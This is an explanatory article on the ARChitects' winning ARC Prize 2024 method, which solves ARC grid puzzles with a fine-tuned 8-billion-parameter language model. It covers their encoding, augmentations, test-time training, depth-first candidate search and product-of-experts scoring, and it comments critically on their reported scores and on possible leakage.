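# The ARChitects' account of their winning ARC Prize 2024 method

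## The benchmark, the contest and the team's scores

The ARChitects are a three-person team that won first prize in ARC Prize 2024, a public contest in which computer programs solve abstract puzzles made of coloured grids. Their entry was a language model (a neural network that predicts text) with 8 billion parameters, which the team had trained further on such puzzles. Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann described the entry in *The LLM ARChitect* (the 2024 paper) in November 2024. They then revised the method and their account of it for *Product of Experts with LLMs* (the 2025 paper), which they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

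Franzen and Disselhoff give Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz as their affiliation in the 2025 paper. Hartmann works for Lambda, which rents out computing power and supplied the team with a server with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). A footnote in the 2024 paper credits only Franzen and Disselhoff with equal contributions to the contest entry, while the 2025 paper lists all three as team members.

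### The puzzles

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019. The corpus now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1, because harder successors exist; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each task consists of a few example pairs, usually three, and a test grid. In every pair an input grid turns into an output grid by the same unstated rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to the test grid. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten colours, which the data files store as digits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small example:

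| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | to be found (8 8 / 8 8) |

The rule is to fill the whole grid with the one colour that is not 0. None of the examples contains colour 8 or has a coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so memorising the three pairs would not help. The real tasks are larger and rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, meaning basic notions of objects, number and geometry.

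An answer counts only if it has the same size as the correct grid and the right colour in every cell, of which there can be several hundred. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. Some tasks have more than one test grid, and under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which uses the same task format, the final score is an average over test grids. The team's results probably include half points because solving one of a task's two test grids earns half a point.

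Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks on which teams can measure their progress (the public evaluation set). Another 100 tasks, which have never been public, decided the contest (the private evaluation set). In mid-2024 the organisers added a semi-private set of 100 tasks for testing commercial models, whose owners see the tasks when the organisers send them over the internet.

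Scores on these sets are not directly comparable. ARC Prize now considers the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 easier than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score higher on them. When it announced the winners, ARC Prize (2024) also described faults in the private set. The set is small and had not changed since 2019, and teams had made roughly 10,000 submissions against it, which increases the risk of overfitting. Teams in the original 2020 contest had also collectively solved 49% of its tasks, all with variants of brute-force search through possible programs. The 2025 paper cites a study by LeGris and colleagues in which the average human participant solved 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks. Only 2.2% of the tasks went unsolved by everyone who tried them.

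Chollet built the benchmark when deep learning did well on narrow tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill from very little information. Language models did poorly. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, 2025) cites an early trial of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without any extra training, that reached 6.75% on the public test set. Chollet attributed such results to the models being "basically frozen at inference time", meaning that their weights stay fixed while they answer, so they learn nothing from the examples they are given. Franzen and colleagues held instead that the models often already have the necessary ability, but that poor data formats and other implementation details keep it from showing.

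### The contest and the placing

The contest ran from June to 10 November 2024 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. Each entry was a program that Kaggle ran on the 100 private tasks for up to 12 hours, or a little over seven minutes per task. The program had no internet connection, so it could not call commercial models such as GPT-4 or Claude. ARC Prize announced that entries would run on a single Nvidia P100 GPU, but the ARChitects ran theirs on two Nvidia T4s, which limited their model to 16 gigabytes of memory. The organisers restricted computing power because they regard efficiency as part of intelligence.

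These limits applied to the run but not to the preparation. The team did the first, longer part of its training beforehand on an H100 and uploaded the result.

During the same months, the organisers ran a second leaderboard, with no prizes, for systems that could call large commercial models and spend about a thousand times as much on computing. Its best entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set with a model small enough to run on a T4 GPU.

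The ARChitects had the second-highest score in the contest but won first prize. A team called MindsAI finished with 55.5%, two points ahead of them. Only open-source entries could win a prize or appear in the official ranking, and teams had until 24 November to publish their code (ARC Prize, *2024 Code Submissions Closed*, 2024). MindsAI chose not to publish, so the organisers list the ARChitects first, with a prize of $25,000. The next eligible team reached 40%. Papers were due on 12 November, when nobody outside MindsAI could be sure what that team would do, so Franzen and colleagues wrote in the 2024 paper that they had secured second place. In the 2025 paper they wrote of "winning" the contest. ARC Prize (2024) also gave the 2024 paper one of five runner-up awards in a separate competition for papers.

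A score near 55% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so a gap of two tasks is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### The scores

The two papers contain five headline figures, and a different trained model stands behind each of them.

| Score | Model size | Measured on | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.5 of 100 | 8 billion parameters | Private evaluation set, during the contest | 2024 paper |
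| 56.5 of 100 | 8 billion | Private evaluation set, in a run that finished after the deadline | 2024 paper |
| 72.5 of 100 | 8 billion | 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks, with the other 300 used for training | 2024 paper |
| 218 of 400 (54.5%) | 3 billion | Whole public evaluation set; trained only on RE-ARC before test-time training | 2024 paper |
| 286.5 of 400 (71.6%) | 8 billion | Whole public evaluation set; trained only on RE-ARC before test-time training | 2025 paper |

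RE-ARC is a collection of small programs by Michael Hodel that generate new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Test-time training means training the model again on the example pairs of the tasks it is about to answer.

The team's official score is 53.5. The late run would have put the team a point above MindsAI, but it never reached the leaderboard. The 72.5 is much higher than either private score. The difference may come from the 300 sibling tasks in the training data, the easier test set and the looser limits on computing outside Kaggle.

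The last two rows refer to the same 400 tasks, so they allow a closer comparison. The scores differ by 17 points, and the higher one, 71.6%, came from a larger model and a revised method. Franzen and colleagues also ran the revised method on a 3-billion-parameter model and got 61.4%. These scores suggest that the revisions account for roughly 7 of the 17 points and the larger model for the other 10. Franzen and colleagues also compare the 71.6% with the average human participant's score of 60.2%.

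OpenAI's experimental o3-preview model broke the record in December 2024, scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87% with more computing power. By 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several of Google's Gemini 4 models shared the top score of 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*. The team's best system had solved 286.5 of the 400 public tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed only five of them at its highest reasoning setting, according to the task list in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

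### The method in outline

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats this until the model produces an end marker. In the team's system, the text consists of the example pairs and the test input, and the continuation is the output grid, with one token per cell. The probability of a complete grid is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Under the exact-match rule, one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, so even a low error rate per cell matters. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 30×30 grid without a mistake only about 41% of the time (0.999^900 ≈ 0.41).

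Researchers call this direct prediction of the output grid "transduction". The alternative is induction, in which the model writes a program for the rule and a computer runs it on the test input. For the small puzzle above, the program would find the colour that is not 0 and fill the grid with it. Li and colleagues, whose work the 2025 paper summarises, found that induction solved 38% of tasks and transduction 43%. Combining them solved 56.75%, because the two methods tend to succeed on different puzzles.

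Induction has a practical advantage because anyone can run a proposed program on the example pairs and discard it if it gets them wrong. A grid that a model predicts directly can't be tested this way. The ARChitects use only transduction, so when their model proposes several grids for the same puzzle, they need another way to tell which is right. Much of their method is designed to do this.

For its contest entry, the team started with Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, a freely available model from Nvidia. It first cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 and encoded each puzzle compactly with those 64. It then fine-tuned the model, which means training an already trained model further on data for a particular job, in this case a large set of ARC-like puzzles.

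The remaining steps took place inside the 12-hour window. The program fine-tuned the model a second time, on the example pairs of the hidden test tasks, which took about 5 hours and 20 minutes by the team's estimate. The model then generated candidate answers, each a complete output grid. The team wrote a depth-first search for this step. It follows one branch of possible next tokens to its end, then backs up and tries the next, abandoning any branch whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Finally, the same model scored every candidate, and the program submitted the best two.

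Nearly every step uses augmentations, which are reversible changes to a whole task that should leave its rule intact. Rotating all the grids of the small puzzle by 90 degrees, or swapping colours 1 and 4 throughout, would not change its rule, which is to fill the grid with the colour that is not 0. In training, augmentations increase the number of puzzles. During the search, they give the model several views of the same task, and an answer it misses in one view may turn up in another. For the final choice, the program multiplies each candidate's probabilities under the different views, so a grid that is probable in one orientation but improbable in another ranks lower.

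## Encoding the puzzles and training the model twice

### From grid to text

Before a language model can work on a puzzle, a program called a tokenizer has to turn the coloured grids into tokens. The tokenizer comes with the model and suits ordinary text, so it often gives one token to a whole word or a group of digits. Another contestant noted in the research log *Iteration 32. Llama 3.2* (2024) that Meta's Llama 3.2 models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. With such a tokenizer, a row of cells in colours 1, 2, 3 and 4, written without spaces, would probably become the two tokens 123 and 4. Putting a 5 in front would shift those cells one place to the right and change the tokens to 512 and 34, so the two rows would have no token in common despite sharing four cells.

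Franzen and colleagues avoided these merged digits with their vocabulary of 64 tokens. The list appears in a preprint of the 2025 paper, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann's *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (2025):

| Tokens | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | 10 | Colours of the cells |
| Newline | 1 | End of a grid row |
| I and O | 2 | Start of an input grid and of an output grid |
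| All other letters, capital and small, except i and o | 48 | Prefix at the start of the task |
| Markers for beginning, end and padding | 3 | Start of the text, end of each output, filler |

The first example pair of the small puzzle in the previous section becomes I10/00/O11/11/ plus an end marker, where each slash stands for a newline. This makes 15 tokens. The team's description of its contest model on a download site, *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-ARChitects-Full-bnb-4bit*, gives a vocabulary of 77 tokens instead of 64, but this doesn't affect the reasons for the change.

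Besides keeping digits apart, the encoding keeps the input short. Language models become slower and less accurate on long inputs, and they can only take in a limited number of tokens at once. A 30×30 grid needs 900 tokens for its cells and 30 for its newlines, so a task with three example pairs of that size, a test input and its answer comes to about 7,500 tokens. The team only considered models that could take in at least 8,000. A smaller vocabulary also saves memory by shrinking the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for every token. But it also means the model can no longer read or write English, so it can't reason in words before it answers.

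The 48 letters of the prefix appear once, before the first example. They carry no information about the puzzle, but Franzen and colleagues were surprised to find that adding them improved the results (in the 2025 paper, "slightly"). They believe that the model learns to use these tokens as "a form of computational buffer". They report no experiment that tests this, and there is a reason to doubt it. The model's computation at each token depends only on that token and the earlier ones. Until the weights change, its computations on the prefix are therefore the same for every puzzle and can't hold intermediate results about a particular one. The prefix may work more like a setting that training adjusts for all puzzles at once. The team also tried extra tokens between each input and its output, where they could hold such results, and found no clear benefit.

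### Augmentations as maps on a task

Franzen and colleagues write a task as a sequence C = (X₁, Y₁, X₂, Y₂, …, Xᶜ, Yᶜ), in which each Xᵢ is an example input, each Yᵢ its output, Xᶜ the test input and Yᶜ the correct answer. An augmentation is a function T that turns C into another task T(C) and preserves its "essential structure". They concede that this phrase is hard to define formally, because a definition would require an understanding of the puzzles themselves. In practice they use three kinds of change:

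- the eight rotations and reflections of a square (including the one that leaves it as it is), with the same one for every grid in the task
- permutations of the colours, again the same throughout the task, with special care for colour 0, which is usually the background
- a new order for the example pairs.

If colour 0 stays fixed, the other nine colours have 9! = 362,880 permutations, and three example pairs have 3! = 6 orders. With the eight rotations and reflections, such a task has 8 × 9! × 3! = 17,418,240 variants. Many of these are identical if the task uses few colours. The small puzzle contains four colours besides 0, so it has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 different recolourings.

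The requirements on T differ between stages. In training, the model learns from T(C) as if it were a real puzzle, so T should preserve the rule. When the model generates answers, T must also be reversible, because the program has to restore the answer's original orientation and colours. For scoring, the model only needs to be able to evaluate the transformed task and candidate meaningfully.

The 2025 paper writes the assumption behind the augmentations as P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p)), where p is a puzzle, s a possible solution, φ an augmentation and P the true probability that s is correct. Applying the same augmentation to a puzzle and a possible solution should therefore not change the probability that the solution is correct. This is an assumption about how people design ARC puzzles, and it can fail.

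Transforming a task does not make its examples contradict each other. If a function f turns every input into its output, then every pair in the rotated task follows the rule "rotate back, apply f, rotate again". But the new rule may be less natural. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule of the older benchmark. After a quarter turn clockwise, the objects slide to the left instead. A solver can still infer this from clear examples. If the examples allow two readings, though, the solver can no longer use its familiarity with falling objects to choose the right one.

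Colours can carry meaning in a similar way. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 500 tasks from the successor benchmark ARC-AGI-2 by hand to decide which colours they could safely change. They allowed no recolouring in 80 tasks and kept at least one colour fixed in 324, such as the grey of a line that serves as an axis. In 45 tasks they locked the black background because it was part of the content.

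The problem is probably smaller for the ARChitects than these counts suggest. Liu and colleagues generated new grids for known tasks and judged them against the official examples, where the axis is grey. The ARChitects also recolour the examples, so if a grey axis turns red, it turns red in every pair, and the examples show that red now marks the axis. The problem remains when the examples alone don't determine what a colour means.

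### The first training

The team tried various base models and got the best results with Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base. According to NVIDIA's page for a sister model, *mistral-nemo-minitron-8b-8k-instruct*, the company made this base model from the larger Mistral-NeMo 12B by pruning and distillation. Pruning removes parts of a network, and distillation trains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. The team's second choice was an uncensored version of Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, which has 3 billion parameters.

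In the 2024 paper, the two models are directly comparable because the team trained one copy of each on the same mixture of data. The larger model solved 72.5 of 100 public evaluation tasks and the smaller one 63.5. In the 2025 paper, the larger model scored 71.6% and the smaller one 61.4%, but their training also differed. The larger model went through its training data 1,200 times, which took 98 hours on an H100, and the smaller one 368 times, which took 15 hours. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from longer training rather than size.

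Fine-tuning all 8 billion weights would have taken a lot of memory, so the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning would change about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 256, which the team chose for the first training, LoRA changes 2 × 4,096 × 256, or about 2.1 million. The team applied LoRA to every layer, including the embeddings, which it trained at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest. It also stored the fixed weights in 4 bits each, so 8 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes instead of the 16 gigabytes they would need at the more usual 16 bits.

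A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. Franzen and colleagues counted only its errors on output grids, starting with the second example pair. They left out the input grids because guessing them would teach the model nothing about the rule, and the first output because nobody can predict it without having seen an example.

The training examples came from four sources. RE-ARC provides new grids for the 400 public training tasks, but no new rules. Its grids are varied. On the tasks it shares with a rival set of generators, Liu and colleagues counted a median of 216 different output shapes per task, against 16 for the rival. The public evaluation set supplied 400 more tasks, and ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built around basic spatial and semantic concepts, supplied another 176. The fourth source, ARC-Heavy, consists of artificial tasks that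 Li and colleagues generated with language models.

The table gives the number of training examples in each mixture, counting every pass through a task as one example.

| Model | RE-ARC | Public evaluation | ConceptARC | ARC-Heavy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RE-ARC only | 147,200 | none | none | none | 54.5% of 400 public tasks |
| Llama, mixed data | 147,200 | 19,200 (300 tasks) | 11,264 | none | 63.5 of 100 public tasks |
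| Minitron, mixed data | 147,200 | 19,200 (300 tasks) | 11,264 | none | 72.5 of 100 public tasks |
| Minitron, contest entry | 294,400 | 51,200 | 22,528 | none | 53.5 of 100 private tasks |
| Minitron, late contest run | 257,600 | 51,200 | 22,528 | 200,000 | 56.5 of 100 private tasks |

The late run was the team's best on the private set. Its figures add up to 531,328, but the 2024 paper gives the total as 531,318, probably by mistake. Because of the augmentations, no example occurred twice in exactly the same form. The late run was the only one that used ARC-Heavy, and it scored three points more than the official entry. On 100 tasks, that gap is too small to show that the artificial puzzles helped.

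### The second training, at test time

In the second training, the model could learn only from the example pairs of the hidden tasks. With three pairs, for instance, it could practise predicting the second output from the first pair and the third output from the first two. This time the team also counted errors on the first output. This makes more sense than in the first training because the model is trained on the same task repeatedly, so its weights may already reflect the rule.

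In the contest entry, this training fitted a single set of rank-64 LoRA matrices to many tasks at once. The program split the hidden tasks into two halves and ran the complete method on both in parallel, one on each of Kaggle's two T4 GPUs. It made four training passes through the data, which took an estimated 5 hours and 20 minutes. The team also tried adding a separate round of training for each task, but dropped it because the slight gain in score didn't justify the extra time.

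For the 2025 paper, which had no 12-hour limit to meet, Franzen and colleagues switched to training separately on each task. The program starts from the same fine-tuned model each time, trains LoRA matrices of rank 32 for 64 steps, and discards them before the next task. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, this takes an average of 51 seconds per task with the 8-billion-parameter model and 12 seconds with the smaller one. All 400 public evaluation tasks would take about 5 hours and 40 minutes with the larger model.

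Training on each puzzle separately prevents the puzzles from interfering with each other. It also works on a single puzzle, whereas the contest entry needed the whole batch in advance. It is unclear how much separate training contributed to the higher scores of 2025, because the search and the scoring also changed. Franzen and colleagues report that varying the test-time training settings made only a marginal difference.

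### Leakage

Leakage means information about a test reaches the model during training. Training on the example pairs of a test task does not count, since every solver receives those pairs and the answer stays hidden. Leakage is a real concern for the 2024 paper's score of 72.5 out of 100, however, because some of the 100 test tasks may have relied on ideas similar to those in the other 300, which the model had trained on with their answers. Franzen and colleagues call this "conceptual leakage" and write that it may have inflated the score "a little".

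The ARChitects' two Llama models give a rough idea of the size of the leakage effect. The one trained only on RE-ARC solved 54.5% of all 400 tasks, and the one also trained on 300 of those tasks and ConceptARC solved 63.5% of the remaining 100. The nine-point difference could mean the effect is more than small, but chance could account for part of it, and a model trained on a wider range of rules may simply become better at puzzles. The comparison can't separate that benefit from leakage.

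For this reason the team used only RE-ARC for the first training of the 2025 model. That model's score of 71.6% is therefore better evidence than the 72.5%, although the two are almost equal. Some doubt remains, because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and may have been in the base model's original training data.

The restriction may also lower the method's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the next contest, describes the winning entry, from the team NVARC, as an extension of the ARChitects' 2024 method that relied heavily on artificial training data. NVARC's entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

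A separate worry is that the team had adjusted its method to the public evaluation tasks over many months. To check this, Franzen and colleagues ran the 2025 system on ConceptARC without changing any settings, and it solved 73.3% of the tasks within two guesses. They could only run this check on the newer model because both contest models had trained on ConceptARC.

In the organisers' tests, reported by Chollet and colleagues, the 2024 entry scored 56.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. This is close to its 53.5% on the private set, so there is no sign that the team had tuned its method to the particular tasks behind the contest leaderboard. It scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as mostly noise.

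## Generating candidate answers and choosing two

Once the second training is finished, the program generates candidates and chooses two of them.

### Greedy and random sampling

The simplest way to get an answer from a language model is greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable next token. It gives one answer per puzzle, which isn't necessarily the answer with the highest overall probability. The most probable token at one cell can lead to a point where every continuation is improbable, and greedy sampling doesn't go back to change earlier tokens.

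Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Franzen and colleagues object that runs often repeat the same answer and can still miss a good one. If the model gives the correct grid a probability of 10%, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires 22 runs. Each run generates its tokens one at a time, which is too slow for a 12-hour contest.

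### The depth-first search

The team's own search collects every complete answer whose probability lies above a fixed cutoff. In the 2025 paper, Franzen and colleagues write it as a function called Explore, which takes a sequence of tokens and a score. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the answer's token probabilities so far. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, but it avoids numbers too small for a computer to store accurately. A cutoff of 10% becomes a threshold of −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30, and a score above the threshold means that the sequence is too improbable. The search begins with the puzzle as its tokens and a score of 0, and Explore then works as follows:

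1. If the last token is the end marker, or the text exceeds the maximum length, return the tokens and their score.
2. Otherwise, run the model to get a probability for every possible next token, and convert these to negative logarithms.
3. Create an empty set for finished sequences.
4. For each possible next token, add its negative logarithm to the current score.
5. If the new score is no higher than the threshold, append the token, call Explore on the longer sequence and put whatever it returns into the set. If the score is higher, skip the token.
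6. After the last token, return the set.

The pseudocode in the 2024 paper lacks step 6, so a program that followed it literally would lose the answers it had collected.

Suppose the answer is a single row of two cells and the cutoff is 10%. The table gives the model's probability for each cell in brackets and leaves out the newline and the end marker.

| First cell | Second cell | Probability of the row | Result |
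|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (0.60) | 8 (0.50) | 0.300 | Candidate |
| 8 (0.60) | 4 (0.35) | 0.210 | Candidate |
| 8 (0.60) | 0 (0.15) | 0.090 | Dropped at the second cell |
| 4 (0.35) | 4 (0.90) | 0.315 | Candidate |
| 4 (0.35) | 0 (0.10) | 0.035 | Dropped at the second cell |
| 0 (0.05) | Not explored | At most 0.050 | Dropped at the first cell |

The search returns three candidates. Greedy sampling would have chosen 8 for the first cell and returned 8 8, although 4 4 is slightly more probable. As the last row shows, the search saves time by ignoring every grid that starts with 0. This is safe because no token has a probability above 1, so adding tokens can never make a sequence more probable.

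The cutoff also limits the number of candidates. Complete answers are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/p of them can each have a probability above a cutoff p. A 5% cutoff therefore allows at most 19 candidates per view. (The 2024 paper gives the maximum as 20, which would require twenty answers with a probability of exactly 5% each.) At a 9% cutoff, 16 views of a task could produce up to 176 candidates, but the team found only 9.3 different ones on average.

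The search always finds the correct grid if the model gives it a probability above the cutoff in at least one view, and otherwise misses it. Misses are a particular risk with large grids, because a grid's probability is the product of the probabilities of its cells. If the model gives each correct cell 99.7% in every view, a correct grid of 900 cells has a probability of only about 6.7%, and a search with a 9% cutoff would miss it. Greedy sampling would find it, since the right colour is the most probable one at every cell.

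A highly probable answer can also be wrong. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a similar depth-first search on a translation model. They raised the cutoff whenever the search found a more probable complete translation, so the search ended with the most probable one. That translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences. The quality score fell from 30.3 with an ordinary approximate search to 2.1 with the exact search. A thorough search can still return bad answers if the model's probabilities are poor, which is why the ARChitects check their candidates again afterwards.

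Two features of the implementation make the search fast. First, the program stores the model's intermediate results for the current branch, so when it backs up, it deletes only the results for the end of the branch and reuses the rest. Second, once one view has produced a promising candidate, the program transforms that candidate to fit the next view and runs the model on all its tokens in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The search then backs up from there to look for alternatives.

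### Comparing the search methods

For the 2025 paper, the team ran several search methods on all 400 public evaluation tasks, using the 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090. Each method worked on 16 views of each task, with each of the eight rotations and reflections used twice, with different random colours and example orders. The main alternative was beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The last column gives the share of tasks solved after product scoring picked two candidates.

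| Method | Correct answer among candidates | Candidates per task | Time to generate (h:min) | Memory | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 7.0 GB | 67.6% |
| Random, four samples per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 7.0 GB | 70.8% |
| Beam search, four beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 14.0 GB | 71.6% |
| Depth-first, 20% cutoff | 73.5% | 4.9 | 5:58 | 7.3 GB | 70.0% |
| Depth-first, 9% cutoff | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 7.3 GB | 71.6% |
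| Depth-first, 0.5% cutoff | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 7.3 GB | 71.8% |

With a 9% cutoff, the depth-first search takes about as long as greedy sampling and solves 16 more tasks, a gain of four percentage points. Four-beam search finds the correct answer more often than the depth-first search but solves the same number of tasks, and it needs nearly twice the memory and four times as long to generate its candidates. Random sampling with four samples per view is also slower than the depth-first search, but it solves only about three fewer tasks.

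Franzen and colleagues urge caution about the time comparison with beam search. Beam search isn't available in unsloth, the software library they used for the other methods, so they ran it in different software, which may have been slower. They argue that beam search would still take longer overall because it produces more wrong candidates, all of which the model must score. The total running times support this. Excluding the time spent generating candidates, the run with beam search took about 34 hours and the run with the 9% cutoff took about 11, although both included the same test-time training.

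Lowering the cutoff from 9% to 0.5% adds the correct answer to the candidates for 30 more tasks, but the number of solved tasks rises by only about one. At 9%, the program picks the correct answer in 94% of the tasks where it is available, compared with 86% at 0.5%. The less probable answers are harder to pick out, and there are nine times as many candidates to choose from. Generating them also takes more than eight times as long.

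In the contest, where time was shorter, the team found that higher cutoffs of up to 20% worked better. The winning entry used 17%, according to the ARChitects' (2025) account of the next year's contest. The team later made the search about 4.7 times faster by guessing the next 16 to 32 tokens at once and using the model to check them together, which let them lower the cutoff to 7%.

### Why the view matters

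The model reads a grid as text, row by row. In a grid 30 cells wide, neighbouring cells in a row are consecutive tokens, but neighbouring cells in a column are 31 tokens apart, counting the newline. To draw a vertical line, the model has to return to the same column in every row. Transposing the grid, which swaps its rows and columns, turns the line into a run of consecutive tokens. Franzen and colleagues report that the model gave a lower probability to solutions with important vertical lines than to the same solutions after transposition.

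Other researchers have found the same weakness in general-purpose models. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) took ARC tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and made a rotated copy of each. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse when the objects were vertical. In the word-search puzzles of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), newer models were most accurate on words that ran from left to right and least accurate on words that ran upwards. Unlike these models, the ARChitects' model had trained on rotated grids, so the size of the effect may be different in it.

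The order of the cells also matters, because the model can use only the earlier ones. It may have to predict a cell at the top of the grid before it reaches the cells at the bottom that would make the answer clear. Rotating the grid by 180 degrees reverses the order, so the model predicts that cell after nearly all the others. The 2024 paper shows a candidate with a wrong line that is barely noticeable in the model's probabilities for the transposed grid but stands out after a 180-degree rotation.

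Rotations and reflections don't help with diagonal lines, for example, which remain spread over many rows in all eight orientations. The ARChitects mention them among the things their method struggled with on ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that their simple augmentations were not enough for the newer benchmark and switched to a diffusion model, which fills in a whole grid and then revises it. With this model they came second in the 2025 contest, scoring 16.53%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

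### Product scoring

To choose between candidates, the program goes back to the same model and asks how probable each candidate is in several views. For a task C, a candidate S and augmentations T₁, T₂ and so on, the score is

score(S) = ∏ᵢ P(Tᵢ(S) | Tᵢ(C))

To score a candidate, the program applies each augmentation to both the puzzle and the candidate, then multiplies the model's probabilities for the candidate across these views. This is fairly quick because the candidate is already complete, so the model can process all its tokens in one pass per view. The contest entry used eight views, and the 2025 system used 16.

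A small example shows how multiplying differs from adding.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.006 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

A has the higher sum because of its two high values, but B's product is 4.5 times as large as A's because A's value from the third view is so low. With only two candidates the program would submit both, but with nine or more it uses the ranking to choose which ones to submit.

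The method multiplies a candidate's probabilities across orientations because a correct answer should be probable in all of them, while a wrong one is likely to be improbable in at least one. But if the rule becomes hard to recognise in one orientation, the correct grid may get a very low probability there, and the product will lower its ranking.

In the 2024 paper, Franzen and colleagues compared six ways of choosing two candidates. The baseline takes the two with the highest probability from the search. The similarity method, which the team had used earlier, ranks candidates by how many cells they share with all the others. The other four methods combine the probabilities from eight views. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

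| Selection method | 8B model, mixed data (100 tasks) | 3B model, mixed data (100 tasks) | 3B model, RE-ARC only (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Similarity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.25 |
| Highest probability in any view | 66.0 | 57.0 | 48.38 |
| Lowest probability in any view | 65.5 | 62.0 | 51.63 |
| Sum | 65.0 | 57.5 | 48.75 |
| Product | 72.5 | 63.5 | 54.5 |

The product ranks first for all three models. Franzen and colleagues report an improvement of "roughly 25% over baseline", which the table only partly supports. The relative gain is about 20% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 23% for the smaller model with the same training data and 7% for the smaller model trained only on RE-ARC. The two larger gains come from tests on 100 tasks, where leakage may have affected the results. The 7% gain comes from a test on all 400 tasks without this problem, so it is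 the most reliable of the three, but it applies only to the smaller model.

The same column shows that using several views isn't enough by itself to improve the result. With the RE-ARC model, adding up the probabilities from eight views gave a worse result than the baseline, which used no extra views.

The 2025 comparison is stronger evidence for the product because it combines the larger model, all 400 tasks and training on RE-ARC alone. With a 9% cutoff, choosing by the product solved 71.6% of the tasks, compared with 68.8% for the lowest probability, 66.6% for the sum and 63.5% for the highest probability. The five-point difference between product and sum is 20 tasks. The product also came first with each of the other seven search settings, but these runs all used the same model and tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations.

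On their project page, Franzen and colleagues conclude that language models "excel more at evaluating potential solutions than at generating them directly". Their figures are consistent with this, but picking two grids out of about nine is easier than producing hundreds of correct cells in a row.

### The theorem

The 2025 paper also gives a mathematical argument for the product. It treats the model's probabilities in each of m views as the opinion of a separate expert, P₁ to Pₘ, and combines them into an ensemble:

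P̄(s) = (1/Z) × (P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₘ(s))^(1/m)

This is the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, divided by Z so that the results add up to 1 over all possible answers. Neither the root nor the division changes the order of the candidates, so the ensemble ranks them as the product does.

The theorem measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q), which is 0 when an estimate Q matches the true distribution P and grows as Q moves away from it. If a puzzle has only one correct answer, the divergence is simply −ln of the probability that Q gives to that answer. The theorem then states:

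KL(P, P̄) = average of KL(P, Pⱼ) over all views + log Z, where log Z ≤ 0

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, which produces the first term, and dividing by Z adds the second. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages add up to at most 1, so Z can't exceed 1 and its logarithm can't be positive. Z equals 1 only if all views agree, and it shrinks as they disagree. The ensemble's error is therefore at most the average error of the single views, and it falls further below that average the more the views disagree.

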